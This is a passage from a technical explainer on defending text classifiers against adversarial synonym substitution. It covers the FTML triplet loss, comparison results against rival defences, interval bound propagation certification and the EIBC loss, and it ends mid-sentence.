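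Schroff's group preferred the triplet loss because, they argue, losses on pairs encourage all images of one person to land on a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets the images vary as long as other people's faces stay further away. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017) also criticizes the contrastive loss for applying one fixed margin to every dissimilar pair. FTML has the same drawback. "Copper" and "Tuesday" must both be α away from "kids", and so must any related word that is not on its synonym list. But FTML also shortens the distance between synonyms, and that distance limits how much a substitution can change the classifier's output.

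### Shrinking and merging

Without the pushing term, training could lower the loss by shrinking the whole embedding table, which the later layers can undo. If the first layer after the table computes Wv + b from a word vector v, multiplying every vector by a constant c between 0 and 1 and dividing W by c leaves the result unchanged. The distances between words are multiplied by c, but the layer becomes 1/c times as sensitive to them, so replacing a word with its synonym changes the layer's output as much as before.

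In the earlier toy example, dividing the vectors for "terrible" and "horrific" by ten reduces the distance between them from 5 to 0.5. If training also changes the score to 6a + 8b − 3.4, the two words keep their scores of −2 and +3, and the swap still flips the label.

FTML limits shrinking by making α a fixed length. Yang's group set α to 5.98, which is 0.7 times the average distance of 8.54 between the GloVe vectors they started from. Suppose synonyms are 3 apart on average and all random pairs are 8.54 apart. Multiplying all the vectors by c then changes the loss as follows.

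| c | Pulling term | Pushing term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 3.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 5.13 | 5.43 |

Shrinking all the distances in the table by 30% lowers the loss without improving robustness, but shrinking them further raises the loss. Once the distances have shrunk by 30%, the loss can fall further only if synonyms move closer together relative to other words. Real distances vary from pair to pair, so the point at which shrinking stops lowering the loss is less sharp than in the table.

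Other methods fix the scale directly. Schroff and colleagues give every face vector a length of 1. Miyato and colleagues had the opposite problem. They trained text classifiers to withstand shifts of up to a fixed size in the word vectors, and a network could make such shifts negligible by learning very large vectors. To prevent this, they subtract the average vector from each word's vector and divide by the standard deviation, with words weighted by frequency in both statistics.

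The pushing term also prevents words from merging. Without it, according to Hadsell and colleagues, training usually puts every item at the same position, and chains of synonym pairs make this more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give this as the reason for keeping a pushing term in their own loss. Yang's group measured their lowest accuracy on unaltered texts when they removed the push from FTML by setting α to zero. The classification loss still tends to keep "shoddy" and "inexpensive" apart, but the triplet loss counteracts this by pulling both words towards "cheap".

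Yang and colleagues introduced the cap at α to prevent the opposite failure, in which distances grow indefinitely. Without the cap, the loss would be the synonyms' mean distance minus the random words' mean distance, plus a constant. If these distances were 3 and 7, their difference would be −4, and multiplying all vectors by ten would make it −40. Training could keep lowering the loss forever by scaling up all the vectors, which would also move synonyms apart.

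### Random words as negatives

For each anchor, FTML draws k = 8 random words, the same as the maximum number of synonyms. They come from the whole vocabulary, so some may be synonyms of the anchor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an anchor that has eight listed synonyms, about one in 780 sets of eight random words contains a synonym. Even then the effect is small. If the anchor has eight synonyms, the loss pulls each one closer with a weight of one eighth. It pushes a synonym that is also among the negatives away with equal weight, so the two cancel for that step. If the anchor has only two synonyms, the pull has a weight of one half and is stronger than the push.

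If a synonym is missing from the list, the loss can only push it away from the word, not pull it closer. FTML may therefore move some true synonyms apart, but this happens rarely, because any particular word is among the eight negatives only about once in 6,250 draws.

The same rarity makes the loss less effective at separating words that are close in meaning but not synonyms. "Shoddy" and "inexpensive" both move towards "cheap" every time "cheap" occurs in a training text, but the loss pushes them directly apart only when one of them is the anchor and the other is in the sample. The random words mostly keep the embedding table as a whole from shrinking or collapsing. The classification loss probably does more to keep near neighbours apart, but it does so only if the difference between them helps to predict the label.

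Choosing the closest non-synonyms as negatives would target such pairs, but Schroff and colleagues found that using the hardest negatives can make the network give every image the same vector early in training. They also warned that mislabelled images would dominate the selection if they searched the whole training set. For words, the equivalent of a mislabelled image is a synonym missing from the list. Missing synonyms are likely to be among a word's nearest neighbours, so always picking the closest unlisted word would often push true synonyms apart.

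### The full objective and the settings

The complete loss for a text x of n words with the correct label y is

L(x, y) = cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β × (1/n) × Σ loss(wᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22. If the five words of "This movie had terrible acting" have word losses of 0.4, 1.1, 0, 3.5 and 2.5, their average is 1.5. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.22 + 1.5 = 1.72.

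The cross-entropy term trains the later layers to classify. It also depends on the word vectors, so as the formula is written, it can move them too. The word losses affect only the embedding table. They don't use the label, so they push "terrible" away from "wonderful" no more strongly than from "copper".

The loss sums over positions in the text, so frequent words serve as anchors more often. A word that never occurs in the training texts moves only when it is used as another word's synonym or as a random negative. A word with no listed synonyms has no distances for the pulling term to average, so only the pushing term can act on it.

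Yang's group used these settings:

- **Synonyms:** the same lists that the attackers use, with k = 8 and δ = 0.5.
- **Margin:** α is 0.7 times the average distance between words before training. This gives 5.98 for the CNN and LSTM, which start from ordinary GloVe vectors, and 1.04 for BERT, whose word vectors start 1.48 apart on average.
- **Weight:** β = 1.
- **Length of training:** 20 passes through the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, and five passes each through two larger collections, Yelp-5 (640,000 reviews with one of five ratings) and Yahoo! Answers (1.4 million texts on ten topics).

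Tying α to the initial distances lets the same rule work for models with very different scales. A margin of 5.98 would be four times the average distance in BERT's table and would force nearly all its words apart. The researchers chose 0.7 and β = 1 as compromises between accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under attack. They compared settings on the test sets, which may make the final results look slightly better than they would on fresh data.

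Replacing Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates, gave almost as much robustness. Chebyshev distance counts only the largest of these differences, so each step adjusts only one coordinate of a pair. Training with it converged poorly and gave much less protection.

### Extra words for BERT

FTML needs one vector per word, which the CNN and the LSTM already have. BERT's vocabulary has only 30,522 entries, many of them word fragments, and its tokenizer splits any word outside the vocabulary into several pieces. If it split "youngsters" in two, FTML would have no single vector to pull towards "kids".

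Yang's group therefore added whole words until the vocabulary contained the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset. This added 29,212 entries, for a total of 59,734, so about 20,800 of the 50,000 words must already have been there. Each new word starts at the average of the vectors of its former pieces, so a word with pieces at (1, 3) and (3, 1) starts at (2, 2). BERT adds position and sentence information to each word vector, and FTML does not change these additions.

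BERT with FTML kept 81.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS when the vocabulary contained the 50,000 most frequent words, but only 64.7% when it contained 30,000. The words still split into pieces are rarer, but an attacker can use them as substitutes. Without FTML, expanding the vocabulary barely changed BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, which was 92.4% with the original vocabulary and between 92.2% and 92.5% with the expanded ones.

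Adding words after pretraining has a drawback that these accuracies may not reflect. BERT learned the original pieces from a large body of general text, but it learns the embeddings of the added words only from the classification dataset. IMDB has enough reviews for this to work, but a small dataset might contain too few examples of each added word.

### Synonyms that stay apart

FTML leaves some listed synonyms far apart. In the earlier example, "substantial" lies an average of 0.0004 from one set of its synonyms (A) and 3.85 from the other (B). Swapping it for a word from B therefore moves the input almost 10,000 times as far as swapping it for a word from A. The attacker's list permits both swaps, so "substantial" remains a weak point in any text that contains it.

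The loss cannot fall to zero for such a word. A word from A and a word from B are not listed as synonyms, so the pushing term penalises any distance below α between them. The distances from "substantial" to these two words add up to at least the distance between the two words, so if A and B stay apart, "substantial" must be far from at least one of them.

The constant pull may explain why "substantial" ended up almost exactly on A instead of somewhere in between. Suppose it has two synonyms fixed at position 0 on a line and one at position 4. At a position x between them, the distances add up to 2x + (4 − x) = 4 + x, which is smallest at x = 0, exactly where the two synonyms are. With squared distances, as in the loss of Hadsell and colleagues, the best position would be 4/3, away from all three synonyms. This example is simplified, since in real training every word moves and the classification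 loss acts too.

The size of these figures suggests that they come from a model that started from GloVe vectors, in which case the margin was 5.98. With that margin, the loss does not push away an unrelated word at the average distance of 6.69, but it would still push away a word at 3.85, the average for set B, if that word were drawn as a negative.

FTML should work better for a word with one clear meaning, because all its synonyms can move to one point. It still does not limit the sensitivity of the later layers, but they would need a sensitivity of 12,500 to shift a score by 5 across a gap of 0.0004. If a network were that sensitive, its scores would shift sharply with almost any other change of word.

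### Triplet losses for images

Researchers had used triplet losses against attacks on image classifiers before FTML. These attacks change many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) used the altered image as the anchor of a triplet. A few months later, *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) did the same and examined how the choice of negative affects the result.

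Their starting point was an observation about the network's internal representations. When an attack succeeds, the altered image's representation moves away from its true class and in among the images of the wrong one. Their method, Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA), counters this in each training step:

1. Take a training image and alter it with a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classification loss. The altered image is the anchor.
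2. Pick a random unaltered image of the same class as the positive.
3. Among a batch of unaltered images from other classes, pick the one closest to the anchor as the negative.
4. Update the network using the cross-entropy on the altered image, the triplet loss and a small penalty on the length of the representations.

In the layer just before the final scores, Mao's group measures distance as 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity. The margins range from 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the dataset, and are small partly because this distance cannot exceed 1.

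On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, TLA classified 50.0% of images correctly under the strongest version of the gradient attack. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains on altered images without a triplet loss, reached 45.2%. On unaltered images, TLA scored 86.2%, ordinary adversarial training 87.1%, and a network without any defence 95.0%.

With random negatives, TLA scored 45.6% under the strongest attack and lost nearly all its advantage. Under a weaker version of the attack, which started from one random point instead of 20, random negatives lowered the score by less than two points. Robustness was best when TLA used the closest negative from a batch of 500 to 1,000 images. With 2,000 images, robustness declined slightly, and each training step took more than three times as long as with a random negative.

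This result does not apply directly to FTML, which protects classifiers well with random negatives. In TLA, the negative marks the boundary that an altered image must not cross, and a random image from another class is usually too far from that boundary to be useful. FTML gets most of its protection from pulling synonyms together, and the random words are needed only to keep the embedding table from collapsing. Harder negatives might still help FTML separate words such as "shoddy" and "inexpensive".

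| | FTML | TLA |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | Single words | Whole images |
| Positive | Every listed synonym | A random image of the same class |
| Negative | Random words | The closest image of another class in a batch |
| Where it acts | The embedding table | The layer before the final scores |
| When the pull stops | At a distance of zero | Once the margin is met |
| Attack during training | None | One for each training image |

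The choice of layer depends on what an attacker can change. Mao and colleagues work near the output, where only a simple calculation remains, so a small shift can change the scores only slightly. FTML works at the input, so the later layers could amplify any distance that remains between synonyms. If synonyms share a vector, however, there is no distance to amplify. An image classifier cannot merge equivalent inputs this way, because an attacker can change every pixel by any amount up to a limit, and there is no short list of equivalent images.

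## Fast Triplet Metric Learning: results under attack

Yang and colleagues tested FTML on three text datasets, three kinds of network and four attack programs. Under attack, networks trained with FTML were far more accurate than undefended networks in every combination, and more accurate than networks with rival defences in all but one.

### The test and its rules

The texts came from IMDB, Yelp-5 and Yahoo! Answers. The networks were a CNN, an LSTM that reads each text both forwards and backwards, and BERT. For each pairing of network and collection, Yang's group ran PWWS, the genetic attack, particle swarm and HLA on 1,000 random test texts. They did the same for undefended networks and for four rival defences:

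- SEM, which gives synonyms a shared code;
- Interval Bound Propagation (IBP), which trains a network using limits on how far any allowed substitution can move its output;
- Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), which trains a network on misleading blends of synonyms' vectors;
- ATFL, which trains a network on texts that a fast gradient attack has altered.

On BERT, FTML was compared only with SEM and ASCC, because IBP's bounds are too loose there to be useful and ATFL had not been extended to BERT. FTML therefore had fewer competitors on BERT than on the CNN, where IBP came closest to it on film reviews.

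The attacks normally take their substitutes from different sources. According to Bouri and Saoud, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, while particle swarm uses HowNet, a database that breaks meanings into basic units. Yang's group instead gave every attack the synonym lists that FTML trained on, so FTML had already pulled together the word pairs that the attacks could swap. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, sets a harder test by giving attackers synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and defenders synonyms from ordinary GloVe.

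Samples of 1,000 texts are also too small to reliably rank defences with similar accuracy. An accuracy of 80% on such a sample has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so a gap of a point or less between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives robust accuracy under PWWS and under HLA, the attack against which FTML's average lead was smallest.

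| Robust accuracy (%) | No defence, PWWS | Best rival, PWWS | FTML, PWWS | Best rival, HLA | FTML, HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 0.6 | 75.9 (IBP) | 81.1 | 77.6 (ASCC) | 82.4 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.2 | 74.2 (ASCC) | 79.0 | 79.5 (ASCC) | 79.7 |
| IMDB, BERT | 16.6 | 72.3 (SEM) | 81.2 | 75.2 (SEM) | 83.1 |
| Yelp-5, CNN | 1.1 | 50.0 (ATFL) | 56.7 | 53.9 (ATFL) | 56.5 |
| Yelp-5, LSTM | 0.5 | 48.5 (ASCC) | 57.5 | 52.5 (ASCC) | 57.6 |
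| Yelp-5, BERT | 2.4 | 50.0 (ASCC) | 55.4 | 54.8 (ASCC) | 55.2 |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 6.8 | 62.5 (ATFL) | 65.1 | 65.0 (ATFL) | 64.9 |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | 12.2 | 61.7 (ATFL, ASCC) | 67.8 | 63.2 (ASCC) | 67.9 |
| Yahoo!, BERT | 20.7 | 66.4 (ASCC) | 70.0 | 68.0 (ASCC) | 70.0 |

Under PWWS, the undefended CNN classified six film reviews in 1,000 correctly, and the CNN with FTML classified 811 correctly. Over all nine pairings, FTML beat the best rival by an average of 5.8 points under PWWS, 5.7 under particle swarm, 5.0 under the genetic attack and 3.1 under HLA.

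FTML led in every case except the Yahoo! CNN under HLA, where ATFL scored 65.0% and FTML 64.9%, a difference of one text in 1,000. Also under HLA, FTML's leads of 0.2 points for the LSTM on IMDB and 0.4 points for BERT on Yelp-5 are too small to count as wins. Yang and colleagues say the gaps are narrower under HLA because it uses only predicted labels, which makes it easier to defend against. The results for the IMDB CNN fit this explanation. Switching from PWWS to HLA raised ATFL's accuracy by 9.2 points and SEM's by 8.3, but FTML's by only 1.3, because FTML had lost less accuracy under PWWS. Against undefended BERT on IMDB, however, HLA was the stronger attack, cutting accuracy to 8.2%, about half of what PWWS left.

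With SEM, the CNN reaches 62.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS when attackers can use eight synonyms per word. SEM's creators reported 71.1% in their own test, which allowed four.

The accuracy of a network trained with FTML barely depends on which attack is used against it. On Yahoo! Answers, BERT's accuracy was 70.0% under all four attacks, and the CNN's accuracy on Yelp-5 was between 56.5% and 56.7%. By contrast, the CNN trained with SEM on IMDB ranged from 61.5% to 70.5%. When four different searches succeed about equally often, there are probably few damaging variants that one finds and another misses, so the measured accuracy may be close to the worst case. IBP, which trains against the worst case directly, has similarly even scores. But FTML provides no proof of robustness, so a different attack could still reduce accuracy further.

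FTML's leads over IBP and SEM have different causes. With the CNN on IMDB, PWWS lowered IBP's accuracy by 5.8 points and FTML's by 7.0, but FTML still finished ahead because its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 6.4 points higher. FTML and SEM were within half a point of each other on unaltered reviews, so nearly all of FTML's 18.9-point lead over SEM comes from better resistance to substitutions.

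FTML also removes much of the advantage of using a larger network. On unaltered film reviews, BERT with FTML was 3.2 points more accurate than the CNN with FTML, but under PWWS the two were equally accurate. On Yelp-5, BERT was the most accurate of the three FTML networks on unaltered texts but the least accurate under PWWS. BERT stayed ahead under attack only on Yahoo! Answers.

### Robust vectors in an ordinary network

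FTML trains the embedding table and the later layers together, so accuracy alone cannot show which part of the network resists the attacks. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues took the vectors from a network trained with FTML on IMDB, froze them in a new network, and trained the remaining layers normally, without the triplet loss. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary GloVe vectors and BERT's original vectors.

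| Network | Source of the frozen vectors | PWWS | Genetic | PSO | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GloVe | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 18.3 |
| CNN | FTML on a CNN | 79.9 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| CNN | FTML on an LSTM | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| LSTM | GloVe | 1.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 17.5 |
| LSTM | FTML on a CNN | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| LSTM | FTML on an LSTM | 80.7 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| BERT | Original BERT | 22.0 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
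| BERT | FTML on BERT | 79.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.5 |

Freezing alone does very little, since accuracy under attack collapsed almost as completely with frozen GloVe vectors as with trainable ones. With FTML's vectors, ordinary training kept robust accuracy near 80%, higher than any rival defence reached on the same network under the same attack. The later layers were not trained against substitutions, so the protection must come from the vectors.

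The CNN and the LSTM were each about as robust with word vectors trained with the other as with their own. The earlier inequality would predict this when synonyms have nearly identical vectors.

Training the later layers alongside the vectors seems to add no robustness. The LSTM scored 79.0% under PWWS when FTML trained the whole network and 80.7% when it used frozen vectors from an earlier FTML run, a difference within the margin of error.

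A developer could therefore train one robust table and reuse it in several classifiers, but the test supports this only for a CNN and an LSTM that started from the same 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and both classified film reviews. Yang's group tried BERT's vectors only in BERT. The classification loss can also move the vectors during FTML training, so a table trained on film reviews may work better for classifying film reviews than for other tasks. Yang's group did not test whether such a table would protect a network that classifies questions by topic.

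### Other losses and distances

Yang and colleagues also replaced the triplet loss with a contrastive loss of a kind that is common in recent work on representations. It differs from the older contrastive loss on pairs by comparing all of a word's synonyms and random words at once:

loss(w) = −log( A / B ),

where

- A is the sum of exp(−d(w, w′)/τ) over the synonyms in S(w);
- B is the sum of exp(−min(d(w, w̃), α)/τ) over the synonyms and the random words together.

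Each term measures how close a word is to w, so A/B is the synonyms' share of the total closeness. The temperature τ sets how quickly closeness decreases with distance. Yang's group tried 13 temperatures from 1 to 60 on the CNN and kept 20, which worked best.

| Robust accuracy on IMDB (%) | Contrastive, PWWS | FTML, PWWS | Contrastive, HLA | FTML, HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 78.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
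| LSTM | 76.5 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| BERT | 71.9 | 81.2 | 63.3 | 83.1 |

The contrastive version still beat all the rival defences under PWWS on the CNN and the LSTM, so the idea of rearranging word distances does not depend on one formula. On BERT, however, the contrastive version fell slightly behind SEM under PWWS and well behind it under HLA.

Part of the difference may come from how strongly each loss pulls synonyms together. Suppose a word has eight synonyms at distance 3 and eight random words beyond the margin of 5.98. With τ = 20, the synonyms' share is 54% and the contrastive loss is 0.62. Moving all eight synonyms onto the word raises their share only to 57% and lowers the loss to 0.55. The same move lowers FTML's loss from 3 to 0, a drop about 45 times as large. Because Yang's group kept the weight β at 1 for both losses, the classification loss had much more influence over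 the vectors in the contrastive version.

BERT's results fit this account, since its accuracy on unaltered reviews with the contrastive loss stayed within 0.3 points of the undefended network's. The temperature may also suit BERT poorly, because Yang's group chose it using the CNN, whose word vectors start about six times as far apart as BERT's. Giving the contrastive loss a larger weight and choosing a temperature for BERT might close some of the gap.

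The choice of distance matters more than the choice between these two losses. Under PWWS on IMDB, the results were:

| Distance in the FTML loss | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 76.9 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Euclidean | 81.1 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| Chebyshev (the maximum norm) | 29.0 | 35.2 | 57.5 |

Networks trained with Chebyshev distance are more robust than undefended ones but far from safe. BERT kept 57.5% accuracy under PWWS but only 22.2% under HLA, so testing with PWWS alone would have made it look more than twice as robust. It seems to take several attacks to find the weak points of partly protected networks, whereas BERT with the standard version of FTML gave similar results under all four.

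FTML is less sensitive to its other two settings, β and the margin. On the CNN, robust accuracy under PWWS stayed steady on all three datasets as Yang's group raised β from 1 to 1,000. When they raised the margin from zero to 1.2 times the initial average distance, robust accuracy rose at first and then declined.

### How many whole words BERT needs

On IMDB, Yang and colleagues found that BERT's robustness rose steadily as they added whole words to its vocabulary.

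| Whole words in BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entries | 43,549 | 47,387 | 51,402 | 55,523 | 59,734 |
| Robust accuracy under PWWS (%) | 64.7 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |

With 35,000 words, FTML would have scored lower than SEM's 72.3%, so it beats SEM on BERT only with a large enough vocabulary. Increasing the vocabulary from 45,000 to 50,000 words added 3.9 points, even though the added words were rarer than the rest. The gains had not clearly levelled off at 50,000 words, so a larger vocabulary might help further.

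The extra words make the model bigger. In this version of BERT, each entry in the table holds 768 numbers, so the 29,212 new entries add about 22 million numbers to store and train.

### Training time

Yang and colleagues say FTML adds very little overhead to ordinary training. Their timings support this for BERT but not for the smaller networks. The table gives the time in minutes for one pass through the training texts.

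| Defence | Yelp-5, CNN | Yelp-5, LSTM | Yelp-5, BERT | Yahoo!, CNN | Yahoo!, LSTM | Yahoo!, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 178 | 9 | 13 | 371 |
| SEM | 4 | 6 | 178 | 9 | 16 | 371 |
| FTML | 12 | 16 | 183 | 22 | 29 | 384 |
| IBP | 12 | 610 | – | 26 | 953 | – |
| ASCC | 32 | 71 | 1,638 | 55 | 125 | 2,523 |
| ATFL | 203 | 290 | – | 444 | 573 | – |

On Yelp-5, FTML adds 5 minutes to training for BERT, 8 for the CNN and 10 for the LSTM. This increases BERT's training time by only 3% but triples the CNN's, because the CNN trains much faster to begin with. On Yahoo! Answers, FTML adds 13 minutes for BERT, 13 for the CNN and 16 for the LSTM. The triplet loss involves only the embedding table, so the time it adds depends mainly on the amount of text. On IMDB, which is much smaller, FTML adds one minute to BERT's 11, and the CNN and LSTM still take one minute after rounding.

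An increase from four minutes to 12 is not a serious obstacle in practice, and most of the other defences take far longer. Training BERT for five passes through Yahoo! Answers would take about 32 hours with FTML and almost nine days with ASCC. On the CNN, however, IBP took the same 12 minutes as FTML on Yelp-5 and only four minutes more on Yahoo! Answers. SEM was the fastest defence in every case, adding almost no training time.

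### Tests by other groups

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of FTML, and no published test applies it to a network newer than BERT. The evidence for its robust accuracy therefore comes from its designers' experiments.

Bouri and Saoud come close to an independent comparison, but they leave out FTML. They tested their own defence, which makes the network less sensitive, on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. All 80 of their results for undefended networks, IBP, ATFL, SEM and ASCC on the CNN and the LSTM match those of Yang's group to the decimal. New runs on random samples would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures appear to be the published ones rather than a replication.

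Restoring that row makes the comparison less one-sided. On the IMDB CNN, Bouri and Saoud report 76.3% under PWWS and 84.3% under particle swarm, while FTML scored 81.1% under both. On the Yahoo! CNN, their defence scored one to two points higher than FTML under the three attacks both groups ran. These gaps don't show which defence is better, because Bouri and Saoud describe attacks that draw on different sources of synonyms. Bouri and colleagues also leave FTML out of their 2026 comparison.

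Results for ASCC show how much such details can matter. Yang's group measured 65.1% accuracy for BERT with ASCC on IMDB under PWWS. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports between 15.1% and 23.1% for ASCC on three networks under the same attack, although all three were more accurate on unaltered reviews than the BERT Yang's group trained. Like ASCC, FTML relies on a list of synonyms, so its accuracy might also fall a long way under a different set-up.

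The study closest to a replication is a 2023 paper on certified robustness by Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the FTML paper. They trained word vectors with a related triplet loss, froze them, and then trained a CNN on IMDB normally. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 77.1%, compared with 8.0% for a CNN without these vectors. Chebyshev distance was again the worst of the three. These results support the idea behind FTML, but the study used a different loss and so did not test FTML's own figures.

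FTML's first author has since worked on a defence that needs no synonym list. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) argue that defenders often cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use. They tested their method on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, but the only synonym-based defence they compared it with was ASCC. They did not try large language models because adversarial training requires so much computation. FTML would require less, but large language models also split rarer words into pieces, so FTML would first need a vector for each whole word, as it did in BERT.

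## A triplet loss for provable robustness

All the evidence for FTML comes from attack programs, which can miss substitutions that would have worked. Wang and colleagues (2023) adapt the triplet loss to help prove that no allowed substitution changes the model's answer. Their Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC) shrinks the box that contains a word's vector and those of its synonyms. Interval Bound Propagation (IBP) then calculates how far the network's scores can move when the word vectors vary within these boxes.

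### What a failed attack can miss

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much an attack can miss. They trained small convolutional networks to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked them with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes. Because they allowed at most three changes per sentence, they could also test every permitted variant. The changes were synonyms in one experiment and typing errors in another, where a letter was replaced with its neighbour on the keyboard.

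| Accuracy (%) | Typos, HotFlip | Typos, every variant | Synonyms, HotFlip | Synonyms, every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 36.5 | 10.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 25.8 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| IBP training | 73.1 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Adversarial training protected only about a third as many sentences against typos as IBP training did in the exhaustive test, although it was the best defence when judged by HotFlip alone.

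The gap was much smaller for synonyms, but sentences also had far fewer variants, at most 5,136 each, compared with about 1.4 million for typos. IMDB film reviews typically have 10³¹ variants, so an attack on them could miss far more. Even in the small synonym test, HotFlip missed a single swap, "provides" for "gives", that changed a sentence's classification from positive to negative.

### Carrying a box through a network

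IBP replaces the search with a calculation. Jia and colleagues and Huang's group both adapted it from image classifiers to text in 2019. In the version for unlimited substitutions, it has four steps:

1. **Draw a box.** For each word, find the smallest and largest value that each coordinate takes among the vectors of the word and its synonyms. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
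2. **Pass it through an affine layer.** Such a layer computes Wz + b from its input z. If the input ranges have centres c and half-widths r, the output ranges have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. **Pass it through a ReLU.** This function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range.
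4. **Compare the scores.** Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed substitution can change the answer.

The proof covers every variant at once because every variant lies inside the boxes.

For a small example, suppose that "terrible" is the only word in a text that an attacker can replace, and that its synonyms are "awful" and "dreadful". The network computes two scores from the word's vector (a, b):

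h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 2), h₂ = ReLU(a − b),

negative = 2h₁, positive = h₂ + 1.

"Terrible" is at (2, 2). In the loose version, "awful" is at (1, 3) and "dreadful" is at (3, 1). In the tight version, "awful" is at (1.75, 2.25) and "dreadful" is at (2.25, 1.75).

| Range | Loose box | Tight box |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 to 3 | 1.75 to 2.25 |
| a + b − 2 | 0 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| h₁ | 0 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
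| a − b | −2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Negative score | 0 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| Positive score | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1.5 |

With the tight box, the negative score is at least 3 and the positive score is at most 1.5, so the label must be negative. With the loose box, the negative score could be as low as 0 and the positive score as high as 3, so these bounds don't prove that the label is negative.

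But a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. Even in the loose version, the network gives the right answer for all three words. "Dreadful" has the smallest margin, scoring 4 for negative and 3 for positive. The proof fails partly because the box includes points where there is no word, such as (1, 1), where the negative score is 0. The proof also combines the lowest negative score, at (1, 1), with the highest positive score, at (3, 1), although no single input produces both.

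If the box extends a distance s from "terrible" in each direction, the lowest negative score is 4 − 4s and the highest positive score is 1 + 2s. The proof works whenever s is below 0.5.

Jia's group took five seconds to certify a CNN on 1,000 film reviews, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

### Training for tight bounds

For an ordinary network, the ranges usually grow so wide that the proof fails. IBP training addresses this by adding a second cross-entropy loss, which uses the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. Training starts with boxes of zero size and gradually expands them to full size. When Jia and colleagues used full-size boxes from the start, their CNN's certified accuracy fell by about five points.

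With IBP training, that CNN had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 IMDB reviews and an accuracy of 75.0% under the genetic attack. These are lower and upper bounds on its robust accuracy, and they differ by less than one percentage point. With normal training, the same design had a certified accuracy of 0.1%.

The word vectors matter a great deal here. Jia's networks pass each GloVe vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, which lets training reshape the boxes. When the researchers removed this layer, or drew the boxes before it, they could not get a CNN above 52.2%. When Huang's group replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, in which synonyms are closer together, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more sentences. The gain was largest for a normally trained network and one substitution per sentence.

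### The EIBC loss

EIBC trains the word vectors specifically to make these boxes small. It keeps the form of FTML's loss but replaces the mean distance to a word's synonyms with a measure of the box:

gap(w) = ‖ max |v(w) − v(w′)| ‖, with the maximum over all w′ in S(w),

loss(w) = gap(w) − mean of min( d(w, w̃), α ) over N + α.

Here v(w) is the vector of w. The maximum applies to each dimension separately, so it can come from different synonyms in different dimensions. The double bars stand for a norm, which combines the maxima into one number. Wang and colleagues use the Manhattan norm, which adds them up, and use the same norm to measure d. In the example above, the gap for "terrible" is 1 + 1 = 2 with the loose box and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 with the tight one.

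The mean distance from a word to its synonyms can be small even when one synonym is far away. Suppose seven of a word's eight synonyms have the same vector as the word, and the eighth differs from it by 4 in each of two dimensions. The mean Manhattan distance is 1, but the gap is 8. A proof depends on the gap, because a single distant synonym is enough to stretch the box. In each dimension, EIBC pulls only on the synonym that is currently furthest away.

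The second part of the loss pushes random words away until they are α from w, as in FTML. Without this push, chains of synonyms could draw unrelated words together. When Jia and colleagues followed such chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 of them ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Wang and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, set α to 10, and use the loss in two ways:

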